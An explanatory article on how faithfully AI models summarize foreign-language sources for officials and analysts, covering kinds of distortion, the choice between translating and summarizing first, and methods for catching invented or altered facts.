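# Faithfulness of cross-lingual summaries written by AI for decision makers

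## What a cross-lingual brief is and what makes it faithful

A cross-lingual brief is a short text that summarizes one or more foreign-language sources in the reader's language so that the reader can decide or act. For example, a desk officer who reads no Persian might get half a page on last night's Iranian television news, and a health official might get a paragraph on a series of local press reports about an unexplained fever. People used to write all of these briefs, but a growing share are now written by language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text.

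Researchers call the underlying task cross-lingual summarization: writing a summary in one language of a document written in another. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Cross-Lingual Summarization*, treat it as a combination of machine translation and ordinary single-language summarization, and regard neither as solved. In their notation a system receives a set of documents $D$ and produces a summary $Y$ made of the words $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The model gives that summary the probability

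$$p(Y \mid D) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid D, y_{1:t-1}),$$

so each word depends on the documents and on the words before it. Nothing in the formula forces the documents to support the result. A smooth continuation with no basis in $D$ can still score well, and Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, made the same complaint about training: systems learned to reproduce reference summaries word by word, which does not necessarily reward them for staying with the source. Faithfulness is the name for what that training leaves unrewarded. A brief is faithful to the degree that it matches its sources, with nothing added, altered or misleadingly left out.

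### Who reads these briefs, and why they cannot check them

Intelligence services have done this work the longest. The CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service collected and translated foreign news daily, and journalists and scholars could subscribe to a broad selection until the end of 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports*. The agency's Open Source Enterprise now runs a platform called OSIRIS. The Aspen Institute (2024) describes it as using a large language model to synthesize large volumes of open-source material for US intelligence agencies.

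Diplomats use similar tools. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, said in June 2024 that a tool called Northstar took in a million articles a day, in over 100 languages, and immediately translated and synthesized them. He said the same work would take people hours or be impossible, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology. That speed and scale are a real benefit, but they also mean that almost nobody in the State Department will have read the originals. In the same report, the department's human rights officials described a research assistant that translates 90 languages into English in seconds.

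The World Health Organization leads Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a system that processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day. WHO's *Collaboration* page describes work on summarizing clusters of articles, in at least one additional language.

Unlike the reader of an ordinary summary, these readers can't check a doubtful sentence just by opening the source. To check an English brief of a Persian broadcast, they need a Persian speaker, and they may not have one. *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026), a Foreign Policy Research Institute opinion piece hostile to machine translation in war, reports that as of 2016, fewer than 500 people across the three British services held a rating of professional proficiency or better in a foreign language. As of 2023, only three of the US Army's eight active-duty special operations formations met their language target. The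 figures are old, and the Institute has a case to make, but the shortage it describes is also why armed forces want the software.

In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024) gave 29 German soldiers half an hour to write a briefing for a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria. The soldiers worked from 50 news texts, some of them from French, Russian, Arabic and Persian sites. Those with AI search, automatic summaries and automatic tagging of names produced clearly better assessments than those without. The experiment tested the three functions together, so it does not show whether the summaries caused the improvement. While tuning the summarizer, the team also found that some settings made the model add too much knowledge from its training data. Someone reading the German summary of a Russian article could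 not have told which sentences came from the article and which from the model.

### A day of Iranian television for $2.14

The GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 As An Agentic International Think Tank In A Box* shows how far the method can now be taken. In late March 2026 the project, which monitors news media around the world, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the complete transcripts of one day's output from two Iranian state channels, IRINN, which broadcasts in Persian to Iranians, and PressTV, which broadcasts in English to foreigners. In a single prompt, the project asked for a list of timely reports that would interest policymakers. An automated loop then had the model write each one, using web searches to find supporting sources. It produced five policy reports for readers such as the US Treasury, Congress and Pentagon planners. The run, including a poster, cost $2.14, and no human took part after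 the first prompt.

GDELT answered "a resounding yes" to the question of whether a model could do the work of a quick-reaction think tank. But its post does not compare the reports with the broadcasts, and readers can spot some errors without knowing Persian. The fifth report dates the killing of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei to 29 February 2026, a day that did not exist, and attaches a citation to it. The third report dates the same strike to 28 February. Two reports describe ordinary public television as "intercepted". Others credit material to channels whose transcripts GDELT had not supplied, including Al-Alam.

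Those are the errors an English reader can catch. The fifth report also describes a student who opposed the government and had fought the morality police in 2022, now vowing on air to fight the Americans. An official is likely to remember and repeat this detail, since it seems to prove that the war had united the country. The official for whom Gemini wrote the report could not check whether the student appeared in the transcripts, though a Persian speaker who had them could do so in minutes.

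### Hallucination, omission and framing shift

An invented example shows what can go wrong, because the reader can check each brief against the source. Suppose a foreign newspaper prints one sentence: the ministry "does not rule out suspending inspections if talks fail", according to two officials. The three briefs that follow are all flawed.

| Brief | What happened to the source | Kind of distortion |
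|---|---|---|
| Two officials said the ministry does not rule out ending inspections if talks fail. | A temporary measure became a permanent one | Hallucination |
| Two officials said the ministry does not rule out suspending inspections. | The condition disappeared | Omission |
| The ministry will suspend inspections if talks fail. | The officials disappeared and a possibility became a plan | Framing shift |

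A hallucination is a statement in the brief that the sources contradict or do not support. Maynez and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the source, as when "suspending" becomes "ending". Extrinsic hallucinations add material that is not in the source, as the first brief would have done if it had included "as it did in 2021". The study's annotators read one-sentence English summaries of 500 English BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70 percent of the machine-written ones. Those summaries came from the small models of 2020, so the rate is no guide to current systems, but the distinction is still useful.

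Omission is harder to define, since every brief leaves out nearly everything. It counts as a distortion when the reader needed the missing part. Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, turn both ideas into something a program can count. They extract the factual entities from the source, from a reference summary and from the generated one, and define

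$$E^{\text{hall}} = E^{\text{gen}} \setminus (E^{\text{src}} \cup E^{\text{ref}}), \qquad E^{\text{omit}} = E^{\text{ref}} \setminus E^{\text{gen}}.$$

An entity counts as hallucinated if it appears in the output but in neither the source nor the reference, and as omitted if it appears in the reference but not in the output. This method is workable, but it misses the error in the second brief in the table, which drops "if talks fail". That phrase contains no name, date or figure, so no entity is counted as omitted.

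The German experiment includes a real example of the same problem. One sample source sentence reported that an air strike on the small rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun had released an unidentified gas. The automatic summary kept the strike, the town and the gas but dropped "rebel-held", even though one of the commander's questions was who controlled the area.

A framing shift is a change in certainty, blame, tone or emphasis, and it can leave every single fact correct. Ryu and colleagues found one when they had the same model summarize the same English article in Korean by different methods. The reference summary had a man accused of manipulating a Wikipedia profile and denying it. One method produced a version in which sanctions had followed "due to" the manipulation. The denial was still there, but the allegation had hardened into something that had happened. (They worked from English outwards,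 the reverse of what most briefs for English-speaking officials require.)

The categories overlap. The third ministry brief also omits its officials, and a strict reader could call "will suspend" a plain falsehood. For the person acting on the brief, the label matters less than whether the mistake is a critical error, meaning one that could change the decision the brief is meant to inform. That depends on the decision as much as on the text. The missing condition is a minor flaw for an official drafting a yearly overview of the country's politics, but it is critical for a negotiator deciding whether to walk out of the talks, because walking out would trigger the suspension. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concedes that AI is good enough for "low-stakes work such as synthesizing documents", but the stakes of a synthesis depend on the decision it informs. Some decisions are also much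 harder to reverse than others, such as boarding a ship, which nearly happened to a Chinese vessel in 2026.

### Faithful is not the same as true

We can tell from the calendar that Gemini's date of 29 February is false. To tell whether it is also unfaithful, someone would have to check whether a broadcast, or a web page the model consulted, had given that date.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source provided, and factuality as agreement with what people know about the world. Summaries often fail on both. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the regulator rejected it. A summary can also be factual but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for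 summarizers, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. If a summary of that passage says water is odorless, the claim is true but still counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the source.

The opposite case, in which a brief is false because it is faithful to a false source, matters more to anyone who follows state media. If a broadcaster invents a victory, the brief should contain the victory. A model that quietly corrected it would hide what the audience at home had heard, which is what the analyst wanted to know. Attribution keeps such a brief from misleading. "State television reported that the base was destroyed" can be both faithful and true while the base is still standing. Without the first four words, the broadcaster's claim would read as the brief's own. One of the GDELT reports comes close to this when it treats television footage of missile tunnels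 90 metres down as having "visually confirmed" that American bombs cannot reach them, since footage of a tunnel cannot show what a bomb would do to it.

Maynez and colleagues favoured a less strict standard, under which a system may add background knowledge if it is correct and improves the summary, as in a sports report by someone who understands the game. They also found that over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong. Better models will have lowered that share, but a brief needs the stricter standard even when the additions are correct, because an official weighing a foreign statement needs to know which words came from the foreign source. The brief can still include background in a sentence marked as such.

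### From two-step systems to general models

From 2003 onwards, according to a survey by Wang and colleagues, researchers either translated the document and then summarized the translation, or summarized first and translated the summary. Mistakes in the first step carried into the second, but training one system to do both required documents in one language paired with summaries in another, and hardly any existed. *NCLS* (2019) created such pairs by machine-translating the summaries in existing single-language collections, then translating them back and keeping those that stayed close to the original. Models trained on these pairs beat the two-step systems by about five points on ROUGE-2, a score that counts two-word sequences shared with a reference summary. *WikiLingua* (2020) added how-to guides in 18 languages, with part of its funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence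 community. Since about 2023, general-purpose language models have replaced these systems. They need no special training or separate system for each language pair, and whether one step or two works better now depends on the model and the language. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 such models. The best, GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, came close to older models trained for the task on word overlap. Human readers still found factual errors in the general models' summaries, and extra training on summarization data tended to add more, possibly because the reference summaries in that data also contained unsupported statements.

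## Choosing when to translate and when to summarize

Anyone setting up a system to write briefs from foreign-language sources has to choose among three methods. In translate-then-summarize, the model translates the whole source and then condenses the translation. In summarize-then-translate, it condenses the source in the original language and then translates the summary. In end-to-end summarization, it reads the source and writes the brief in a single pass. The choice affects how many errors reach the brief and determines what material a checker can use when someone doubts a sentence.

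### Where an error enters and whether a later step can repair it

Suppose the ministry sentence from the earlier example, "does not rule out suspending inspections if talks fail", appears in the middle of a long article.

With translate-then-summarize, errors can enter at either step. If the model translates "suspending" as "ending", even a perfect summary of the translation will mislead the official. The summarizer can then add errors by dropping "if talks fail" or changing "does not rule out" to "will".

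With summarize-then-translate, the summarizer can drop the condition before the text is translated, so the translation will lack it too. The translator can also still turn "suspending" into "ending". It has fewer chances to make errors because it translates only a few sentences, but every error it makes appears in the brief.

An end-to-end model works from the original text throughout, so no error passes from one step to the next. It can still make all of these mistakes, and there is no later step to catch them.

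In two-step methods, the second step works only from the intermediate text, so it can correct the first step's errors only by guessing. In *HistXLS*, Schöffel, Zeulner and colleagues (2026) tried to produce one-sentence German summaries of medieval Latin charters issued by Emperor Frederick II, a job that now takes senior Latin scholars. When they translated first, one model turned the Latin *curas* ("cares") into the German for "horses", in a grammatical sentence. When they summarized first, a summarizer built for modern news inserted Pope Benedict XVI into a charter, and the translator kept him in the German version.

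The charters show how errors carry over from one step to the next, but they are a poor guide to how much damage those errors do. The best two-step system scored 0.511 on the team's scale from 0 to 1, while a large general model that did the whole task in one step after seeing ten examples scored 0.712. But the two-step systems used only small, off-the-shelf models. The team did not test large models in them, reasoning that splitting the task would not help a large model. The scale also measured wording, format and length, but not factual accuracy.

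*WikiLingua* and other work from around 2020 argued against the two-step systems of the time because errors build up from step to step. Wang and colleagues repeated this argument in 2025, citing studies from 2019 and 2021, but tested only end-to-end summarization. Models have become much better at both translating and summarizing since those early studies, so the first step now passes on fewer errors. It is therefore unclear whether the old ranking still holds.

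### What each method leaves for a checker

Translate-then-summarize leaves a full translation in the reader's language. A desk officer who doesn't read Persian can compare the brief with the translation and find a missing condition or an invented date. The officer can't find a mistranslation this way, because the same wrong word appears in both. A Persian speaker can find one by checking only the passages behind the brief's main claims, but would have to read more of the original to find what the translation left out.

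Summarize-then-translate leaves a short summary in Persian, which doesn't help the desk officer. A Persian speaker can compare it with the English brief in a few minutes and catch any error the translation introduced, but has to go through the whole broadcast to find out whether the summary was fair to it.

End-to-end summarization produces no intermediate translation to check the brief against. An office can have a different system translate the source afterwards. This has an advantage over translating first, because the brief isn't based on that translation, so a mistranslation in either one will often show up as a disagreement between them. The officer won't know which version is right, but will know to ask a Persian speaker. This check is weaker if both systems are prone to the same mistake, and the office has to pay for a translation that wasn't needed to produce the brief.

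### Three methods on the same 200 articles

In June 2026 Ryu and colleagues published a direct comparison of all three methods. They had four open models summarize each of 200 English news articles in 24 other languages. The models were small by current standards, with between 2 billion and 20 billion parameters. Another language model, acting as judge, scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The closest of these to faithfulness is consistency, which is agreement with the facts in the article.

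The table gives the average consistency scores. The high-resource group has 15 languages, including Chinese, Russian and Arabic. The mid-resource group has six, including Persian and Hindi, and the low-resource group consists of Burmese, Khmer and Georgian.

| Model | Method | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Translate-then-summarize | 3.79 | 3.29 | 1.67 |
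| | Summarize-then-translate | 3.71 | 3.28 | 1.55 |
| | End-to-end | 3.65 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | Translate-then-summarize | 4.14 | 4.03 | 2.02 |
| | Summarize-then-translate | 4.09 | 3.95 | 3.20 |
| | End-to-end | 4.25 | 4.12 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Translate-then-summarize | 4.51 | 4.23 | 4.01 |
| | Summarize-then-translate | 4.50 | 4.23 | 4.02 |
| | End-to-end | 4.57 | 4.32 | 4.08 |
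| gpt-oss-20b | Translate-then-summarize | 3.89 | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| | Summarize-then-translate | 4.32 | 4.06 | 3.50 |
| | End-to-end | 4.33 | 4.06 | 3.28 |

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did better with two steps than end-to-end. For the other three models, the end-to-end approach scored highest or tied for highest in almost every case. The exception was gpt-oss-20b in the low-resource languages, where summarizing in English and then translating the summary scored higher (3.50 against 3.28).

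For the strongest model the method hardly mattered. Qwen3.5-9B's three scores in high-resource languages lie within 0.07 of each other. The same model scored 4.80 when it summarized the articles in English, so working in another high-resource language cost it about 0.23 even with the best method, and working in a low-resource language cost it 0.72. An office with a model like this one has more to fear from a language the model knows badly than from the wrong order of steps. (Chinese was no handicap at all: at 4.81, its end-to-end score was level with the English one. Ryu and colleagues describe the Qwen models as trained mostly on Chinese.)

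Some models scored much lower when they translated first. In high-resource languages, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.89 translating first and 4.33 end-to-end. Tiny-Aya-Global, a small model built for many languages, scored 4.43 in Khmer end-to-end but only 2.01 when it first translated the whole article into Khmer. Ryu and colleagues suspect that errors in the long translation carried over into the summary. Translating first also turned the Wikipedia allegation into a settled fact.

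Readers would have had trouble noticing the difference in faithfulness, because both kinds of summary were about equally fluent. In high-resource languages, the judge gave gpt-oss-20b's translate-first summaries 4.80 for fluency and its end-to-end summaries 4.82.

The averages also hide considerable variation between languages. Tiny-Aya-Global's average end-to-end score of 3.25 for low-resource languages includes 4.43 in Khmer and 1.50 in Georgian. Even among languages that a model handles reasonably well, it can describe a cup match correctly in one and incorrectly in another. A team choosing a method should therefore test it in the language it will use, rather than rely on an average for a group that includes that language.

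A model judge produced all these scores, and such judges may be less reliable outside English. In a smaller study by Wang and colleagues, human readers checked end-to-end summaries of 100 samples across six languages for factual errors. These readers found statements with no basis in the source in 8 percent of GPT-4's summaries and 17 percent of those by LLaMa-2-13B, a much smaller model. Both models are now old, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current systems.

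An office that trains its own end-to-end model could miss new errors if it checks only automatic scores. In this study, the extra training that added errors also improved those scores. LLaMa-2-13B's score for word overlap with the reference summaries rose from 21.5 to 37.7, while the share of its summaries with invented material rose from 17 to 23 percent.

### Looking for a hidden draft

Ryu and colleagues looked for signs that a model working end-to-end internally follows one of the two-step methods. If it did, researchers might be able to recover a draft from inside the model and give it to a checker.

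A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's result becomes a word. A technique called the logit lens converts the state at each earlier layer into a word too, showing roughly what the model would have written had it stopped there. With it, Ryu and colleagues measured how far each layer had got with the translation. Their translation score for layer $l$ is an average over the whole summary:

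$$T_l = \frac{s_{l,1} + s_{l,2} + \dots + s_{l,N}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the length of the summary in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes one at a time. The value $s_{l,t}$ is 1 if the likeliest token at position $t$ is in the script of the target language. Otherwise it is the confidence of a language-identification program that the token belongs to that language. A summarization score is an average of the same kind:

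$$Q_l = \frac{m_{l,1} + m_{l,2} + \dots + m_{l,N}}{N},$$

where $m_{l,t}$ is the highest probability that the layer gives, at position $t$, to any token found in a reference summary. The team computed this score once with an English reference and once with a reference in the target language.

The English summarization score stayed low in all layers. If the models had summarized in English first, it should have risen in the middle layers, before the translation score. The translation score and the target-language summarization score rose together near the end, with a jump around layer 23 in Qwen3.5-2B, layer 29 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 35 in Tiny-Aya-Global. The models therefore don't seem to contain an English draft that anyone could recover.

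The evidence is only suggestive. The target-language summarization score can hardly rise before the layers start producing target-language words, so the two scores would tend to rise together whatever the model was doing.

The team tracked errors in the same way, using a program that recognizes numbers, units, dates and times. Invented items became likely at about the same layers where the translation appeared. The probability of omitted items stayed close to zero at every layer, so the lens gives no sign that the model was about to write them and then dropped them. This makes it less likely that omissions can be detected by looking inside the model.

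Ryu and colleagues then tried to correct the model at the point where its errors appeared, a technique known as activation steering. They recorded the model's internal states while it summarized the same article in English and removed the component that distinguished English from the target language. Averaging what was left gave them an anchor $\bar{A}$. As the model wrote its summary in the other language, they moved its internal state $\mathbf{h}$ a tenth of the way towards that anchor:

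$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + 0.1\,(\bar{A} - \mathbf{h}).$$

In the five languages reported for Qwen3.5-2B, steering raised consistency from 3.23 to 3.35 in Arabic and from 3.05 to 3.25 in Korean, barely changed it in Greek and Bengali, and lowered it from 1.34 to 1.19 in Georgian. Even the improved scores were lower than the 3.53 in Arabic and 3.42 in Korean that the same model reached by translating first. Steering also needs access to the model's internal states, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide. For now, an office with a small model would do better to have it translate first and then summarize.

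### What changes when the brief is in English

Ryu and colleagues tested only summaries from English into other languages, so their poor results for translate-then-summarize may not carry over to briefs in English. Direction matters most for this method. To summarize an English article in Georgian, the model has to translate the whole article into Georgian and then summarize the Georgian text. If the article is in Georgian and the brief is in English, the model translates into English and summarizes English text, which is what it does best. In that direction, summarize-then-translate is the method that requires the model to summarize in its weaker language.

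In *VoxSumm*, Jeon, Maltais and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated speech to turn BBC news articles into recordings in English and 24 other languages. Three models then wrote one-sentence summaries of the English recordings in the other languages, and of the other recordings in English. The main score, BERTScore, measures how close a summary is in meaning to a reference summary.

Summaries into English nearly always scored better than summaries out of English. Translating first instead of summarizing first lowered the average score by 0.081 out of English but by only 0.012 into English. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to a model having more room to make mistakes when it translates a long document than when it translates a short summary. Some of the advantage for English may come from the scoring, because BERTScore isn't necessarily on the same scale in every language.

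Most of the 0.081 comes from a single failure. When Qwen3-Omni received no examples, translating first cut its score by 0.448 out of English and by 0.071 into English. Without that case, the average loss is about 0.011 out of English and zero into English. Models in these tests had to translate and summarize within one reply, and some never produced the summary. Jeon and colleagues report limiting replies to 256 tokens in all their experiments, which is shorter than most news articles, so a model that wrote out its full translation may have reached the limit before it could summarize. A briefing system can avoid both problems by requesting the translation and the summary separately.

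Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also wrote GDELT's reports on Iranian television, was the strongest model in the test. Translating first made almost no difference for Gemini, changing its BERTScore into English by +0.005 with examples and by -0.001 without them. This suggests that an office that buys a leading model can have a full translation to inspect with little or no loss of quality. But BERTScore doesn't check facts, so a summary with "ending" in place of "suspending" would probably score about as well as the correct one. A one-sentence summary also leaves little room for the details that a half-page brief can get wrong.

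Translating into English first can help a great deal when a model reads the source language badly. The evidence comes from a related task, judging whether claims are true. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model's accuracy rose from 17.89 to 50.53 percent on Romanian material after machine translation into English, and from 24.74 to 64.21 percent on Greek. A Qwen model that was more accurate before translation gained less, about 8 points on Romanian and 4 on Greek.

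Translation didn't close the whole gap. The Llama model reached 80 percent with English material, and the study attributes part of the remaining gap to context lost in translation. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found a gap between languages in summaries too, with five models representing European Parliament speakers less faithfully when they spoke a language other than English.

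### Languages with little text to learn from

The case for translating into English before summarizing looks weaker in Palen-Michel and Lignos's *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025). They had two mid-sized models translate news articles from 13 languages into English, summarize them and translate the summaries back, then compared the results with summaries that models wrote directly in the original language. In all 13 languages, the route through English scored below the best direct result. The gap was widest in Burmese, where Aya-Expanse scored 23.88 directly and 8.10 through English on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

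Much of that gap may have little to do with faithfulness. A text translated into English and back will use different words from the reference summary even if it keeps every fact, and ROUGE-L penalizes those differences. Palen-Michel and Lignos used only automatic scores because they couldn't afford human readers.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the English route, because the best direct result sometimes came from a third model that was never tested on that route. Gemma-3 allows a fairer comparison because it was tested on both. It scored lower through English in 12 of the 13 languages and slightly higher in Lao.

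More importantly, an English-speaking official doesn't need the summary translated back out of English. The summaries in this study went through that extra step, in the direction where models do worse. The results are a reason to be careful with languages such as Burmese and Khmer, but they don't show that translating first is the wrong way to produce an English brief from them. To settle that, a study would have to run all three methods from low-resource languages into English and have speakers of those languages check the facts.

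### Which method to choose

For a well-resourced language and a strong model, the scores give little reason to prefer one method over another, so the choice depends on who will check the brief. If the only available checker reads only English, translate-then-summarize is best, because it is the only method that automatically produces an English translation to check the brief against. If nobody will read a translation, end-to-end summarization is cheaper and at least as good, so it suits sorting through thousands of articles to decide which ones deserve a proper brief. An office can then translate those articles in full.

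A weak model should translate before summarizing. The smallest model in Ryu and colleagues' test did best in that order, though only slightly, and the fact-checking results also suggest this order for English.

Summarize-then-translate suits a team that has a speaker of the source language, such as an embassy with local staff. That person can correct mistakes in the short summary before the model translates it for the brief. This works only if the model can summarize well in the source language, which none of the models in the charter experiment could do in Latin.

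For low-resource languages, the recommendations in the table rest more on judgement than on measurement. The full translation is most likely to be wrong in these languages, and an English reader cannot tell when it is. It therefore seems safer to keep the translation separate from the brief, so that a mismatch between them can reveal an error. If the model is also weak, the brief will be poor whatever the order of steps. Qwen3.5-2B scored below 1.7 out of 5 with all three methods.

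| Source language | Model | Who needs something to inspect | Method favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced, such as Russian or Arabic | Strong | A checker who reads only English | Translate-then-summarize, as two separate requests |
| Well-resourced | Strong | Nobody, at the sorting stage | End-to-end |
| Well-resourced or mid-resource | Weak | Anyone or nobody | Translate-then-summarize |
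| Any that the model summarizes well | Strong | A speaker of the source language | Summarize-then-translate, with the speaker correcting the summary first |
| Low-resource, such as Burmese or Khmer | Strong | Any checker | End-to-end, plus a separate translation from another system |
| Low-resource | Weak | Anyone or nobody | None of the three; use a human translator |

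## Finding invented and altered facts

Some briefs will contain facts that the source does not, whichever method an office chooses. A checker who looks only for things that seem odd will miss many of these errors, because a sentence with a wrong date reads as smoothly as one with the right date, so it helps to know which kinds of error to look for. The examples in the table are made up for illustration.

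| Kind of error | In the source | In the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Names and transliteration | An Arabic paper mentions one official twice | "Mohammed al-Husseini" and "Muhammad Hussaini" appear as two officials |
| Numbers and units | A Chinese budget of 30 *yi* yuan, which is 3 billion | 30 billion yuan |
| Dates and calendars | An Iranian deadline at the end of 1405 | A deadline at the end of 2026 |
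| Negation | The ministry does not rule out suspending inspections | The ministry rules out suspending inspections |
| Who did what to whom | The army accuses the militia of shelling a town | The militia accuses the army of shelling a town |
| Idioms read literally | A Russian senator promises to "show them Kuzma's mother", meaning to teach them a lesson | The senator offers to introduce them to Kuzma's mother |
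| Details from the model's own knowledge | "The defence minister", with no name | The name of a minister who left office last month |

An English reader would question only the idiom. Iran's year 1405 runs from March 2026 to March 2027, so the deadline in the brief is almost three months too early, but the English text contains no sign of this.

Someone with very little Persian can check numbers and dates against the original, because they only need to learn ten digits. Checking negation takes someone who reads Persian well, because one extra letter at the front of a written verb turns "goes" into "does not go". Working out who did what can also be hard, because Persian often leaves out the subject and has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so the model has to choose one in English.

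The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, lists dozens of invented or altered facts in chatbots' answers to questions about the news. When Ukraine's public broadcaster asked about the change of name to "Gulf of America", ChatGPT confused the Gulf of Mexico with the Persian Gulf. In an answer for Lithuania's broadcaster, it credited President Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, although the article it cited had the right name. It also reported a count of seven bird flu cases in the United Kingdom as the count for "the UK and Europe", an error that a checker who compared only the digits would miss.

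Altered quotations are harder to find when the summary and its source are in different languages. In a German answer about Turkey, the AI search engine Perplexity quoted a statement that the criteria for EU membership "remain unmet". The European Parliament had said that they "are not up for negotiation", so the change turned a statement of principle into a verdict on Turkey. A German reader could discover this by searching the source article for the quoted words. That search wouldn't help someone checking an English brief of the same article, because even an accurate quotation would be a translation.

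### Did the translation or the summary go wrong?

Once a checker has found an error, they need to know whether summarizing or translating caused it, because the remedies differ. In *Revisiting Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked whether a summary in the source's own language contained the same error. If it does, the error came from summarizing, but if the error appears only in the other language, it came from translating. For example, an English brief might say that a ministry may "end" inspections when the Persian article says "suspend". If a Persian summary also says "end", a better translator won't fix the error.

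Chen and colleagues applied the test to 600 Chinese summaries of English documents. They took 100 from the training portion and 100 from the test portion of each of three collections that researchers use to build summarizers: NCLS (news), XMediaSum (interviews) and XSAMSum (chat messages). Two professional translators compared each Chinese summary with the English document, then checked whether any errors they found were also in the English summary. The table gives the percentage of summaries with factual errors. Some summaries had errors of both kinds.

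| Collection | Portion | Any error | Error from summarizing | Error from translating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCLS | Training | 67 | 46 | 47 |
| NCLS | Test | 60 | 36 | 40 |
| XMediaSum | Training | 27 | 11 | 19 |
| XMediaSum | Test | 27 | 10 | 18 |
| XSAMSum | Training | 35 | 13 | 23 |
| XSAMSum | Test | 20 | 7 | 13 |

Between 7 and 46 percent of the same-language summaries contained an error before they were translated. These rates describe the collections and don't directly measure errors in the briefs a current language model would write. But they help explain why extra training on such data added factual errors in the 2025 experiments by Wang and colleagues. In the NCLS training sample, two out of three summaries contained an error. The test portion was little better, so a model that reported the facts correctly could score lower because its summary differed from an incorrect reference.

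People had corrected the machine translations in the NCLS test set without seeing the original articles. Chen and colleagues give an example of what such a procedure can miss. An English summary in one collection mentioned an "Ex-Viking", meaning a former player for the Minnesota Vikings American football team, but the Chinese version called him a former pirate. Reading the summary alone would not have revealed the mistake, but checking the article would have. Words with more than one sense accounted for about 42 percent of the translation errors on average, more than any other type. Depending on the collection, consulting the original document would have resolved between 56 and 89 percent of all translation errors.

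The test shows where an error first appears, which isn't always where it started. The pirate counts as a translation error because "Ex-Viking" is good English, but the summarizer had cut the context that the translator needed.

The remedy is to give the translator the document as well as the summary. When Chen and colleagues had professionals translate English summaries of conversations without the conversations themselves, 11% to 31% of the Chinese translations contained an error. When the same translators could see the conversation and correct the English summary, the rate fell to between 0% and 2%. An office that summarizes first can easily do the same by including the original article in the translation request.

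The test is easiest to apply to summarize-then-translate, because the same-language summary already exists. With translate-then-summarize, a checker can look for the error in the full translation. If it is there, the translator made it. After end-to-end summarization, someone can ask the model for a summary in the source language, but this new text may skip the doubtful passage or get it right by luck, so the result is only a hint.

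### One article, three cup matches

A model can also report different facts from the same source depending on the language it writes in. Ryu and colleagues cite an English article about Scottish football, in which Hibernian were to play Falkirk in the semifinals of the Scottish Cup. The German summary described the match correctly, but the match became the final in the Hungarian summary and a semifinal of the "Champions Cup" in the Turkish one. All three languages use the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't explain the errors.

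The German summary has a different mistake, which Ryu and colleagues don't mention. According to the article, another team wanted to "go four clear in second", meaning second in the league and four points ahead of the team in third. The German summary has that team extending its lead over second place, which would put it at the top of the table. The Hungarian summary makes much the same mistake. The Turkish summary, which got the cup wrong, correctly puts the team in second place.

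None of the three is reliable, and each would mislead its readers about something different. If an organization circulates one brief in several languages, people at a meeting could disagree about the facts even though everyone had read the brief carefully. The program that Ryu and colleagues used to count invented items would not have caught the wrong match either, because it checks only for items such as numbers and dates.

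### How often chatbots get the news wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) is one of the largest international tests of how chatbots handle the news, though it tested answers to questions, not summaries. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible, and some added questions about local news. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers.

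Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45 percent had at least one significant problem, though not always a false statement. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and included links that did not support the claim and missing links. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12 percent had a serious problem with the quotation.

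Even the 20 percent figure can't be treated as an error rate for briefs, because the chatbots had to find their own sources, and some of their worst mistakes came from old ones. Copilot, for example, told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. A briefing system that starts from that morning's paper has much less opportunity to present old news as current.

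Other mistakes in the study could easily occur in a brief. Gemini's answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster described American tariffs on Canada and Mexico as applying to "fentanyl-related items". It cited the right source, a White House page, but according to that page the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT's answer to the German broadcaster DW named Olaf Scholz as the current chancellor after he had left office. If a model added his name while summarizing an article that referred only to "the chancellor", the brief would contain an invented fact in an otherwise correct sentence.

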